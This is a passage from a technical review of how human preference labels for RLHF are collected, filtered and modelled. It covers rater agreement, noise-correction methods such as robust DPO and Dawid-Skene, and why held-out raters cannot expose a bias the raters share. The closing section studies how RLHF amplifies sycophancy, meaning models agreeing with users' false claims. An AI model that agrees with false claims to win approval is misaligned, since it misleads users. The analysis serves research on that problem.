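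But this check would give the same result if the raters and the researchers shared a bias, and the formula assumes that there is none. It converts 73% agreement into 84% accuracy by assuming that no pairs are misleading. If raters are right only 16% of the time on misleading pairs, agreement stays at 73%, but accuracy falls to 77% when a tenth of the pairs are misleading and to 70% when a fifth are.

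Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work, which may be a systematic bias. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts.

### Why raters disagree

The calculation above treats every disagreement as a mistake by one of the raters. Zhang and colleagues challenge this. They looked for pairs on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those where no one had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of them from each dataset to draw up a list of causes, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common were:

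| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

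Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences and that more than 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 involved an error in an answer, which one rater may have missed or taken less seriously than another. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, and their classifications agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A rater who chose the longer answer might have liked its length or clicked without reading.

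Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment suggests a larger role for inconsistency. Their students compared the two answers in each pair directly and, at another time, scored the same answers separately. In 12% of cases, a student's scores favoured the opposite answer from the one they had chosen directly. Two different students favoured opposite answers in 19% of direct comparisons and in 14% of comparisons based on scores. People therefore contradicted themselves nearly as often as they contradicted one another. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement under one method did not do so under the other, whereas stable differences in taste should have produced more overlap. The change of method may account for some of the reversals, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" vague, so the experiment can't show how much of the inconsistency was random.

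Unclear questions also lower agreement. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was five to seven points higher when raters judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they combined them into one preference. Raters who agree about both qualities can still disagree about which response is better overall if they weigh the qualities differently. Separating the questions is one way to raise agreement that probably also improves the labels, because it makes clearer what raters should judge.

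Labels that reflect raters' preferences about length are unreliable measures of correctness, and their errors cancel out only if preferences for long and short answers are balanced. But Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that preference data favour long answers overall, even though individuals often disagree about length. Such disagreement is compatible with an overall bias. If 60% of raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers, two raters agree only 52% of the time, yet a reward model that fits their labels exactly scores the longer answer 0.41 higher.

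The study of causes also can't show how common misleading pairs are, because it covers only pairs on which raters disagreed and so excludes any pair that misled all four raters.

### Raising agreement by dropping labels

The high kappas for NVIDIA's datasets come partly from dropping labels that disagree. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair. They then removed the 10% of pairs on which even these three labels were more than two points apart. For example, if four raters give −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar labels are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair is removed.

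The two steps raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also removed pairs whose average label rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878. They call the rise evidence that removing outlying labels is effective at improving agreement. This is true, but the procedure almost guarantees it. If five raters chose between A and B by flipping coins, at least three would choose the same answer for each pair, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement while accuracy remained 50%.

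Filtering can still improve real data. With only two possible labels, keeping the three most similar of five is the same as taking a majority vote, which corrects random errors but makes the labels on misleading pairs even less accurate. The remaining labels would agree perfectly in both cases, so the filtered kappa is little evidence of accuracy. The raw kappa is a better measure of how consistently people applied the instructions.

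Reward models trained on *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored well on a standard benchmark, so the filtering evidently left useful data. But Wang and colleagues don't report how the models would have scored without filtering. OpenAI's summarisation team compared filtered and unfiltered data and found that filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and leaving out raters with poor agreement rates didn't help. One would expect this if many of the discarded labels contained random errors that training could average out.

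### Selecting raters who agree with staff

Developers can also raise agreement by choosing who labels. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 candidate raters a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. This probably removed people who answered at random, but the researchers later observed that the remaining raters seemed to share a preference for longer answers.

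Agreement with staff is a good test of accuracy only if the staff are right. Suppose Ana and Ben apply to be raters. Ana judges like a rater from the unbiased pool and is right on 85% of pairs, while Ben judges like one from the biased pool and is right on 71%. If the staff know every correct answer, they agree with Ana on 85% of pairs and with Ben on 71%. But if the staff always get the misleading pairs wrong, they agree with Ben on 85% and with Ana on 71%, so a pass mark of 75% would tend to select Ben, the less accurate rater.

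Once the test has selected many people like Ben, they will also agree with the staff in later checks, and the developer may take this as confirmation that the test worked. Bai and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by choosing crowdworkers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They measured agreement only afterwards and called the 63% rate poor. Their method may have let in less careful raters, but it didn't require anyone to share the staff's opinions.

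Screening doesn't always raise agreement among raters. Ouyang and colleagues tested their training raters for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. The second group did not take these tests, yet its members agreed with one another more often.

### Paying for agreement

A developer might instead pay raters a bonus when their labels match someone else's. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how to pay raters whose effort the developer can't observe in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, a rater labels each pair either carelessly, by flipping a coin, or carefully, choosing each answer with the same probability as a person drawn at random from the population. The developer inspects a sample of the labels and bases the rater's pay on the result.

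Liu and colleagues consider two contracts, one that pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold and one that raises pay steadily with measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could see quality directly. For large samples, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus and to 1/n under the steady increase, where n is the number of inspected labels. Going from 100 to 400 inspected labels would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size under the fixed bonus and to 25% under the steady increase.

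The model is designed for preferences that have no correct answer, so "quality" means care. On questions that do have a correct answer, paying for care can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose the company compares a rater's labels with those of a careful expert from the same population, and 85% of that population would choose the correct answer. A careful rater matches the expert 74.5% of the time, and a careless one, who guesses at random, matches 50% of the time. The payment therefore encourages care, which raises the rater's accuracy from 50% to 85%. On a misleading pair, where only 15% of the population would choose correctly, the matching rates are the same, so the payment still encourages care. But accuracy falls from 50% to 15%, because a careful rater in this model follows the misleading cue.

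Liu and colleagues argue that checking raters against experts works poorly for preferences, because people can legitimately disagree with the expert. They propose checking each rater's consistency with themselves instead, which avoids penalizing raters for unusual tastes. But like any test of a rater's stability, this can't expose a lasting bias, because a rater can be consistently biased.

Real raters can also look things up, which the model leaves out, and a bonus might encourage them to do so. But if the bonus depends on matching other raters, looking things up may not pay. In the earlier example, where 90% of raters choose the longer answer whether or not it is correct, a rater who always chooses the longer answer matches a colleague 90% of the time. A rater who spends ten minutes checking the facts and always finds the correct answer does more work but matches a colleague only half the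 time, and so earns less.

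## Statistical models of label noise and what they assume

Converting an agreement rate into an accuracy requires an assumption about how raters make errors. Statisticians have built such assumptions into models that estimate raters' error rates, or adjust training to account for them, without knowing the right answers. These models handle random label noise well, but when raters share a bias, the most common models leave it in place and some make it worse.

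### A constant rate of random flips

The simplest model gives every label the same probability ε of coming out reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use it to correct preference training. Let p be the probability that a label would favour A over B if nothing reversed it. The recorded label favours A if it started that way and stayed put, or if it started as B and flipped:

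observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting one half from both sides leaves (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) on the right. While ε is below 0.5, the first factor is positive, so flips move every probability towards 50% without changing which answer is more likely to be recorded as preferred. With ε = 0.15, for example, a p of 0.90 becomes 0.78. At ε = 0.5, every probability becomes 50%, so the labels carry no information.

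A reward model that fits the flipped labels therefore ranks the answers correctly but makes the gaps between their scores too small. Chowdhury and colleagues' remedy is a corrected penalty. They develop it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels directly instead of fitting a separate reward model first. If L is the usual penalty for a label as recorded, and L′ is the penalty for the same label reversed, then

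corrected penalty = [ (1 − ε)L − εL′ ] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected penalty works because its average equals the penalty for the unflipped label. Let C be that penalty and R the penalty for the reverse label. With probability 1 − ε the program receives the unflipped label and computes [(1 − ε)C − εR] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε it receives the flipped label and computes [(1 − ε)R − εC] / (1 − 2ε). When the two results are weighted by their probabilities and added, the R terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]C / (1 − 2ε), which equals C. Over many labels, training with the corrected penalty on noisy data therefore aims at the same result as ordinary training on clean data. The same formula works for a reward model.

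The correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as clean data would, which is about twice as many at ε = 0.15 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored an average of 0.88 on the classifier. Corrected DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.78 without the correction, 0.94 with it and 0.99 on clean labels. The researchers created the noise themselves, so the experiment shows that the correction works on the kind of noise it assumes.

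For real raters, a developer would solve the first equation for p:

p = (observed probability − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the imaginary pools, 85% of raters choose the same answer to each pair, so ε = 0.15 is a natural guess. On an ordinary pair, the better answer gets p = 0.70/0.70 = 1. On a misleading pair, the 85% favour the worse answer, so the worse answer gets p = 1. A reward model that fits the labels exactly scores the worse answer 1.73 higher without the correction. With the correction, no finite gap is large enough to fit p = 1, so training widens the gap until something else stops it. A more cautious guess of ε = 0.10 gives p = 0.94 and a gap of 2.71, still in favour of the worse answer.

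The correct flip rate for a misleading pair would be 0.85, but the model requires ε to be below 0.5. Knowing the overall error rate wouldn't solve the problem. In the biased pool, 29% of labels are wrong, but setting ε to 0.29 gives p = 0.56/0.42 = 1.33, which is not a probability.

A more conservative method adds εL′ to the penalty instead of subtracting it. With ε = 0.15, this shrinks the score gap from 1.73 to 1.07, so on misleading pairs the worse answer still scores higher, but by less. In the film review experiment, this method scored 0.83, below ordinary DPO.

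Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows ε. In practice, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing the results on labels kept out of training. But these held-out labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels, so a shared bias affects the choice of ε too. The votes also limit ε, because the observed probability always lies between ε and 1 − ε. If 97% of a very large group agree on a pair, for example, ε cannot be above 0.03.

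### Estimating each rater's errors

Some raters are more careful than others, and a model with a single flip rate does not account for this. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates error rates for each rater separately. Medical researchers use the same idea to assess diagnostic tests when no test is accurate enough to serve as a gold standard for the others. Walter and Irwig, in a review of these methods, call them "latent class" models because the true classification is hidden.

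In the version for preference labels, each pair has a hidden true label, A or B, and each rater has an error table like this one:

| Better answer | Rater records A | Rater records B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 80% |

This rater leans slightly towards A, perhaps because A appears first on the screen.

The model also assumes that raters' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true label is fixed, knowing whether one rater erred doesn't help predict whether another did. The probability of any set of votes is then a product of table entries. Suppose three raters, each described by this table, vote A, A and B. If A is better, the probability of those votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%. If B is better, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the probability that A is better is now 8.1/(8.1 + 3.2), or 72%.

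At the start, nobody knows the error tables or the true labels, so the algorithm estimates them in turn:

1. It takes the majority vote on each pair as a first guess at the true label.
2. It compares each rater's labels with the guesses and fills in that rater's error table.
3. It uses the tables to recalculate the probability that each answer is better, which gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
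4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximization. The reweighting can reverse a majority vote. If raters err equally often in both directions, one rater who is right 85% of the time outweighs four who are each right 60% of the time.

Raters' accuracies can be estimated from their votes alone. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for three tests, which simplify for preference labels if the developer shuffles the answers and each rater errs equally often whether the better answer comes first or second. The correlation between two raters' labels is then (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Suppose the correlation is 0.42 between the first and second raters, 0.28 between the first and third, and 0.24 between the second and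 third. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the last gives 0.49, which is (2p₁ − 1)², so the first rater is right 85% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second rater and 70% for the third.

This calculation works if the truth is the only thing that makes the raters agree. A shared bias also makes them agree, and the formula counts that agreement as accuracy. According to the 2007 paper, the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

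The two imaginary pools produce the same pattern of votes, so the Dawid-Skene model gives identical results for both. It estimates that every rater is right 85% of the time, although the biased pool's raters are right only 71% of the time. If three raters from the biased pool choose the same answer, the model gives that answer a 99.5% probability of being better, but it is better only 80% of the time.

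The raters in the biased pool judge each pair independently, but their errors violate the model's assumption of conditional independence. That assumption requires errors to be unrelated once the true label alone is fixed, and these raters' errors also depend on whether the pair is misleading. If one rater gets a pair wrong, there is a 59% chance that the pair is misleading, and a second rater gets it wrong 56% of the time. If the first rater is right, the second is wrong only 18% of the time.

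### Different error rates that fit the same votes

A more elaborate model can allow for errors that raters or tests share, which is useful in medical statistics. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that several tests may measure the same biological marker, so a patient with an unusual level of it can get wrong results from all of them.

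In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard name two extensions that later methods build on. In a Gaussian random effects model, each patient has a hidden quantity, drawn from a bell curve, that affects all of their test results. A finite mixture model divides patients into hidden groups, such as clear cases that the tests always classify correctly and unclear cases that they can misclassify.

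According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that estimated error rates are sensitive to the assumed relationship between the tests, yet it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which assumption is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that competing models gave substantially different estimates and that researchers could rarely distinguish the models with ten or fewer tests. Labels correspond to tests here, and few developers buy as many as ten per pair.

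Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it predict the same data. The imaginary pools give an exact example. The table shows three accounts of a dataset in which two raters agree 74.5% of the time:

| Assumption about the pairs | Three raters unanimous | Five raters unanimous | Accuracy of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike, raters 85% accurate | 61.75% | 44.4% | 85% |
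| 49% obvious, raters guess on the rest | 61.75% | 52.2% | 74.5% |
| 80% ordinary, 20% misleading | 61.75% | 44.4% | 71% |

With three labels per pair, all these accounts fit equally well, even though the accuracies they imply differ by up to 14 points. Five labels per pair are enough to rule out the mixture of obvious pairs and guesses, because it predicts more unanimous votes. But no number of labels can distinguish the unbiased pool from the biased one.

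*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a medical study of tests for a genetic variant, argues that assuming conditional independence is sometimes reasonable. It acknowledges that positively correlated errors would make the tests look more accurate than they are, but argues that with more than three tests, researchers can check the assumption by adding correlation terms to the model and seeing whether the fit improves. The study's own data showed no convincing sign of correlated errors.

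This defence is somewhat convincing for laboratories that use different methods, because their mistakes are likely to have different causes. It is weaker for raters from one pool, who read the same text under the same instructions. The suggested check would also miss the bias in the biased pool, because the simple model already fits that pool's votes perfectly and adding correlation terms can't improve the fit.

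A small number of gold labels, which come from a more trustworthy method than an ordinary rater's judgement, largely removes the ambiguity. According to the National Institutes of Health summary, a follow-up study by Albert and Dodd found that a small percentage of gold standard results made the estimates insensitive to the assumed relationship between the tests. In the imaginary pools, a developer with gold labels for 100 randomly chosen pairs could expect one rater to get about 85 right in the unbiased pool and 71 in the biased pool. Chance would typically shift each number by about four, so 100 pairs would usually be enough to tell the pools apart.

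### Correlated raters and persistent leans

The earlier correction for correlated raters has a general form. If n raters judge something and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of raters is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary if the developer repeated the exercise. With independent errors, the variance is proportional to 1/n. Correlation between pairs of raters multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. When ρ is 0, the effective number of raters is n. When ρ is positive, the effective number levels off at 1/ρ as n grows, so with a correlation of 0.1, a million raters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If correlations exist only within separate groups, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of 1,000 raters, the n in the denominator is the size of one group.

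In the biased pool, the correlation between two raters' errors on the same pair is 0.38, the difference between the 56% and 18% above. Any number of these raters is therefore worth at most 2.6 independent raters who are each right 71% of the time. This fits the 80% ceiling on the biased pool's majority vote, which holds however many raters are added. Three independent raters with 71% accuracy would also reach 80% by majority vote.

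The developer can't calculate this correlation from the votes, because that requires knowing which labels are errors. The votes give only the correlation between labels, which is 0.49 in both pools. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured how strongly raters' judgements correlate within the groups that do this work.

Systematic bias can shift the average label even if errors are uncorrelated across labels. In one model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters working under conditions that change the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, which moves the average by fδ. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error of the average is 1.6 points, so the developer might not notice the shift. With 100,000 labels, the standard error falls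 to 0.16 points, but the average is still centered on the biased value of 53%.

Training the language model can then magnify this bias. The shift adds 0.12 to the favoured answer's score relative to its rival's. If training reaches the exact optimum of its objective, this multiplies the favoured answer's odds against its rival by e^(0.12/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. With β = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

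Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress is a cause of such a bias, and predict that distressed raters will favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and delay any practical advice. Raters might bring this stress from earlier work moderating violent or abusive material, or develop it while judging answers to prompts about self-harm, abuse or crisis. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

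Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose several tests of their hypothesis, which implies that a rater's preference for emotionally validating answers should grow with exposure to disturbing material. Only the companies that hold the raters' records can check this. Outsiders could check whether trained models use this style much more on prompts about distress than on neutral ones, but a company might have designed its model that way. Labels that stay stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

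Like a test of each rater's stability, these checks would miss a lasting fondness for confident prose on every topic.

### Noise that depends on the item

Errors are more common on some items than on others. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) proposes a simple model of this, in which raters always agree on easy items and flip coins on hard ones. Suppose two raters label 1,000 items and agree on 900, with a kappa of 0.8. Coin flips should produce about as many agreements as disagreements, so the 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the 900 agreements are also on hard items. That would make 11% of the agreed labels unreliable. Allowing for chance, the figure could be as high as 13.8% at the 95% confidence level.

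In a second example, five raters all agree on 660 of 1,000 items. Kappa is lower, at about 0.64, but so is the estimated share of agreed labels that are unreliable, at 3.5%, because five raters guessing at random rarely all choose the same label. A dataset with a lower agreement score can therefore have more reliable labels among the items on which all raters agree.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also explain why uneven noise can harm training more than noise that flips labels at a constant rate. Hard items probably share features, so their errors are concentrated in one region of the data instead of spread across all of it. For one popular learning algorithm, they found that the resulting error on easy items may not shrink however large the dataset becomes.

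Their model would still probably count a misleading pair as easy if all five raters chose the wrong answer.

Developers can also let the noise vary with how strongly a rater prefers an answer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an existing method that converts four levels of preference, from strongest to weakest, into probabilities that the chosen answer is better, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. They call such numbers arbitrary and propose a model that learns the boundaries between levels from the data. Using strength in either way makes sense if strong preferences are more accurate. If a fluent, confident style makes raters strongly prefer a wrong answer, the label will have a large influence on training when it should have little or none.

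Researchers have also tried to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give these figures:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
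| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset. The estimates are the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model that learned from other labels in the same dataset, and flags the label if a sufficiently confident prediction contradicts it. The figures therefore measure how often labels depart from a learned pattern, which may itself be wrong. Pan and colleagues don't say which model supplied the predictions.

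A program that had learned exactly which answer most raters in each imaginary pool prefer could flag every label that differs from that answer. It would flag 15% of the labels in both pools, so the estimated noise would be 15% in both. In the unbiased pool, the flagged labels would be exactly the wrong ones. In the biased pool, they would be a mix of wrong labels on ordinary pairs (12% of all labels) and correct labels on misleading pairs (3%). The program would miss the wrong labels on misleading pairs, another 17% of all labels, because they match the majority. The true error rate in the biased pool is therefore 29%. Deleting the flagged labels would raise accuracy there from 71% to 80%, but it would also remove every correct label on the misleading pairs.

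The 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore weak evidence that its labels are correct. It may not concern comparisons between answers, because Pan and colleagues used the dataset's ratings of how severe the harm in each answer was in their training experiments. Those ratings are probably easier to predict than preferences. In the related *Safe RLHF* project, the 66.5% agreement on safety implies that at least about 17% of the safety labels were wrong, if each comparison had one right answer.

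The 38.97% estimate for HH-RLHF also needs careful interpretation. The sample count is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the public training set, which suggests that the estimate treats each answer separately, as Pan and colleagues' reward models do. Annotators might prefer an answer to a poor alternative but reject the same answer when the alternative is good. A program given only one answer at a time will therefore fail to predict many labels, even if they are all correct.

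Pan and colleagues also propose a training method that leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar texts. To test it, they treated the existing labels as correct, reversed some of the training labels at random and measured how well their models predicted the unaltered test labels. This shows whether the method can remove the added noise, but a model that copied a bias shared by the test labels would still be counted as successful, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation.

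### Correcting a bias with trusted labels

Some methods can correct a bias if the developer has a small set of trusted labels. They compare ordinary labels with trusted ones on the same items, then subtract the average difference from the estimate that ordinary labels give elsewhere. For example, ordinary labels might favour the longer answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate random sample of 400 similar pairs, ordinary labels favour it in 61% and trusted labels in 50%. The difference is 11 points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 49%.

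Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapt it to language model training, where the cheap labels come from an AI model and the trusted ones from people. At each training step, they use the human labels to calculate how the model being trained should change, then use the AI labels to make this calculation less noisy.

A full correction removes the bias on average, but its precision depends on the number of trusted labels. Frankel and colleagues show that, except in special cases, adding more cheap labels can't reduce the random error below a floor that shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trusted labels in each step. Their method therefore applies only part of the correction when the bias is small compared with this random error. With unlimited cheap labels, the best fraction to apply is

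a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the cheap labels' bias and S is the random variation per trusted label that the cheap labels can't explain. If B is 0.1, S is 1 and n is 100, then B² and S/n are both 0.01, and the best choice is to remove only half the bias. This leaves an average squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.01 for the full correction. If n rises to 10,000, the fraction is 0.99. The method estimates these quantities as training proceeds, and Frankel and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods when human labels were scarce.

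A developer could apply the same formulas with ordinary raters' labels as the cheap set and gold labels as the trusted one. The result would depend heavily on the gold labels' quality, because the method measures bias as a departure from them. If the gold labels came from the biased pool of raters, and an AI model chose correctly on the misleading pairs, the method would count its correct choices as bias and the correction would push the model towards the raters' mistakes.

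The trusted pairs must also be a random sample of the kind of pairs that need correcting. A developer might choose mathematics problems because a program can easily check the answers. But raters may judge those pairs accurately and still be misled by confident answers about medicine. The measured bias would then be close to zero, and the correction would leave the medical labels unchanged.

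## Validation by held-out raters from the same pool

Many questions have no gold labels, so developers measure how often a reward model matches human labels held out of training. When the held-out labels come from the same pool of raters as the training labels, a high match rate shows that the model has learned how the pool judges, but not whether the pool judges correctly.

### Holding out comparisons, prompts or raters

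A developer can hold out comparisons, prompts or raters, and each choice reveals a different failure.

Held-out comparisons show whether the model has memorised individual labels, including their random errors. A large model can fit a rater's mistake on one pair exactly, and it will then do better on the pairs it trained on than on others. But the training labels must not already imply the held-out ones. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, took many pairs from each ranking. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, a model that has learned those two labels will also rank A above C, because its scores must fall in the same order. Splitting pairs from one ranking between training and testing would therefore raise the model's test score through memorisation. The team had a related problem during training, when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and the model overfitted in a single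 pass. They solved this by processing each ranking as a unit.

Held-out prompts test whether the model can handle new requests. One customer might send dozens of nearly identical prompts for product descriptions, and a random split would put some in the training set and some in the test set. Ouyang and colleagues therefore split their data by customer, so that nobody supplied both training and test prompts, and accepted at most 200 prompts from each customer.

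Held-out raters show whether the model has learned the tastes of particular people. A standard reward model doesn't receive the rater's name, so it learns a blend of everyone's tastes, weighted toward raters who gave more labels. If a few prolific raters dislike bulleted lists, the model will score them lower. New raters who don't mind lists will then disagree with the model more often than the original raters did.

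| Held out | What a lower score on the held-out data suggests |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | The model memorised particular labels |
| Prompts | The model works mainly on requests like those in training |
| Raters | The model learned the tastes of particular people |

Developers can run these checks on the reward model or on the language model it helps train. A reward model might be accurate on the answers in its test set and still give high scores to a rare kind of bad answer. Training the language model can make such answers common, so good results for the reward model don't guarantee good results for the language model.

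### InstructGPT's two experiments

In one of two tests of InstructGPT with held-out raters, Ouyang and colleagues used a second group of raters, who came from the same vendors as the training raters but hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training raters, who chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time.

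The other experiment tested the reward model. The team divided their training raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four groups, and measured how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the left-out groups.

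A drop of 2.8 points is small. Two training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a held-out rater's choice almost as well as another rater would have. A better reward model may still be possible, because one that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty.

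Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers", and both experiments support this. If the reward model had mostly learned raters' personal quirks, its accuracy on the left-out group would have fallen much further. They call the work with new raters preliminary and say it doesn't establish how the models would perform with broader groups of users, or on prompts where people disagree.

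It also leaves open whether the old and new raters made the same mistakes. For truthfulness, the team had other evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers that many people get wrong. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The new raters' preferences did not reveal this, since they greatly preferred all the InstructGPT models to the GPT-3 baselines. However, the difference in truthfulness was small, and the raters were judging different prompts and considering other qualities too.

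### Why a shared bias passes

The argument that a shared bias will pass this check has three premises:

1. With enough labels, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that most raters in the pool choose.
2. Fresh raters from the same pool choose each answer as often as the training raters did.
3. The developer counts the model as right when it picks the same answer as a fresh rater.

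In both imaginary pools, 85% of raters choose the same answer for each pair. A reward model fitted to unlimited labels also picks that answer, so a held-out rater from the same pool agrees with it 85% of the time. This rate doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it is the same in both pools even though the model is right on every pair in the unbiased pool and on only 80% of pairs in the biased pool.

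| | Unbiased pool | Biased pool |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model matches one fresh rater | 85% | 85% |
| Fitted model matches the majority of five fresh raters | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Fitted model picks the better answer | 100% | 80% |
| A model that is always right matches one fresh rater | 85% | 71% |

Hiring more fresh raters for each pair makes the result look better without making it more informative, because majority voting again removes only random errors.

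In the last row of the table, a model that always picks the better answer matches a held-out rater from the biased pool only 71% of the time. A developer who used held-out raters to choose between the two models would reject the one that is always right.

The third premise only describes the check. The first can fail, for example if the reward model is too small to detect the confident tone that sways the raters. Such a model might choose correctly on some misleading pairs, but this would lower its match rate. The developer would see the lower rate as a defect and might well try to fix it by collecting more labels or training a larger model. The retrained model would then learn the bias.

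### No two groups of raters are identical

One could object to the second premise because raters differ in how easily a confident answer fools them. Two groups therefore never have exactly the same bias, and the difference should lower the match rate.

This is true, but the difference between two random groups from one pool is usually small. Suppose half the raters in the biased pool fall for a misleading pair 70% of the time and the other half always do. The average is 85%, as before. In random groups of 20 raters, the average will mostly lie between 78% and 92%. Since only a fifth of the pairs are misleading, this variation moves the match rate by little more than one percentage point in either direction. The fresh group would side with the correct answer on these pairs only if its average fell below 50%, which is more than ten standard deviations from the expected value.

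A larger difference would still be hard to interpret. If a fresh group fell for misleading pairs 75% of the time, the match rate would be 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 75% = 83%. Fresh raters from an unbiased pool would produce the same figure if they were a little less careful and judged 83% of pairs correctly instead of 85%. InstructGPT's drop of 2.8 points could likewise reflect differences in taste, care or bias.

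Held-out raters can therefore reveal only the part of a bias that differs between them and the original raters. The part both groups share raises the match rate, even if the rest differs. To make the difference large enough to be useful, a developer would have to recruit, instruct or equip the new raters differently, which would make them a different pool.

### How training enlarges a small bias

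A shared bias may reverse few individual verdicts and still greatly affect the trained language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

They begin with the usual objective for training the language model. At its exact optimum, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a weight and then rescaled:

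π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · w(y) / Z, with w(y) = e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting, though Shapira and colleagues use the symbol for its reciprocal. Z is the average weight under the starting model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. The average of g is then the probability of agreement. After training, this average equals the old average of g · w divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

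change in agreement = [ average of g · w − (average of g)(average of w) ] / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z

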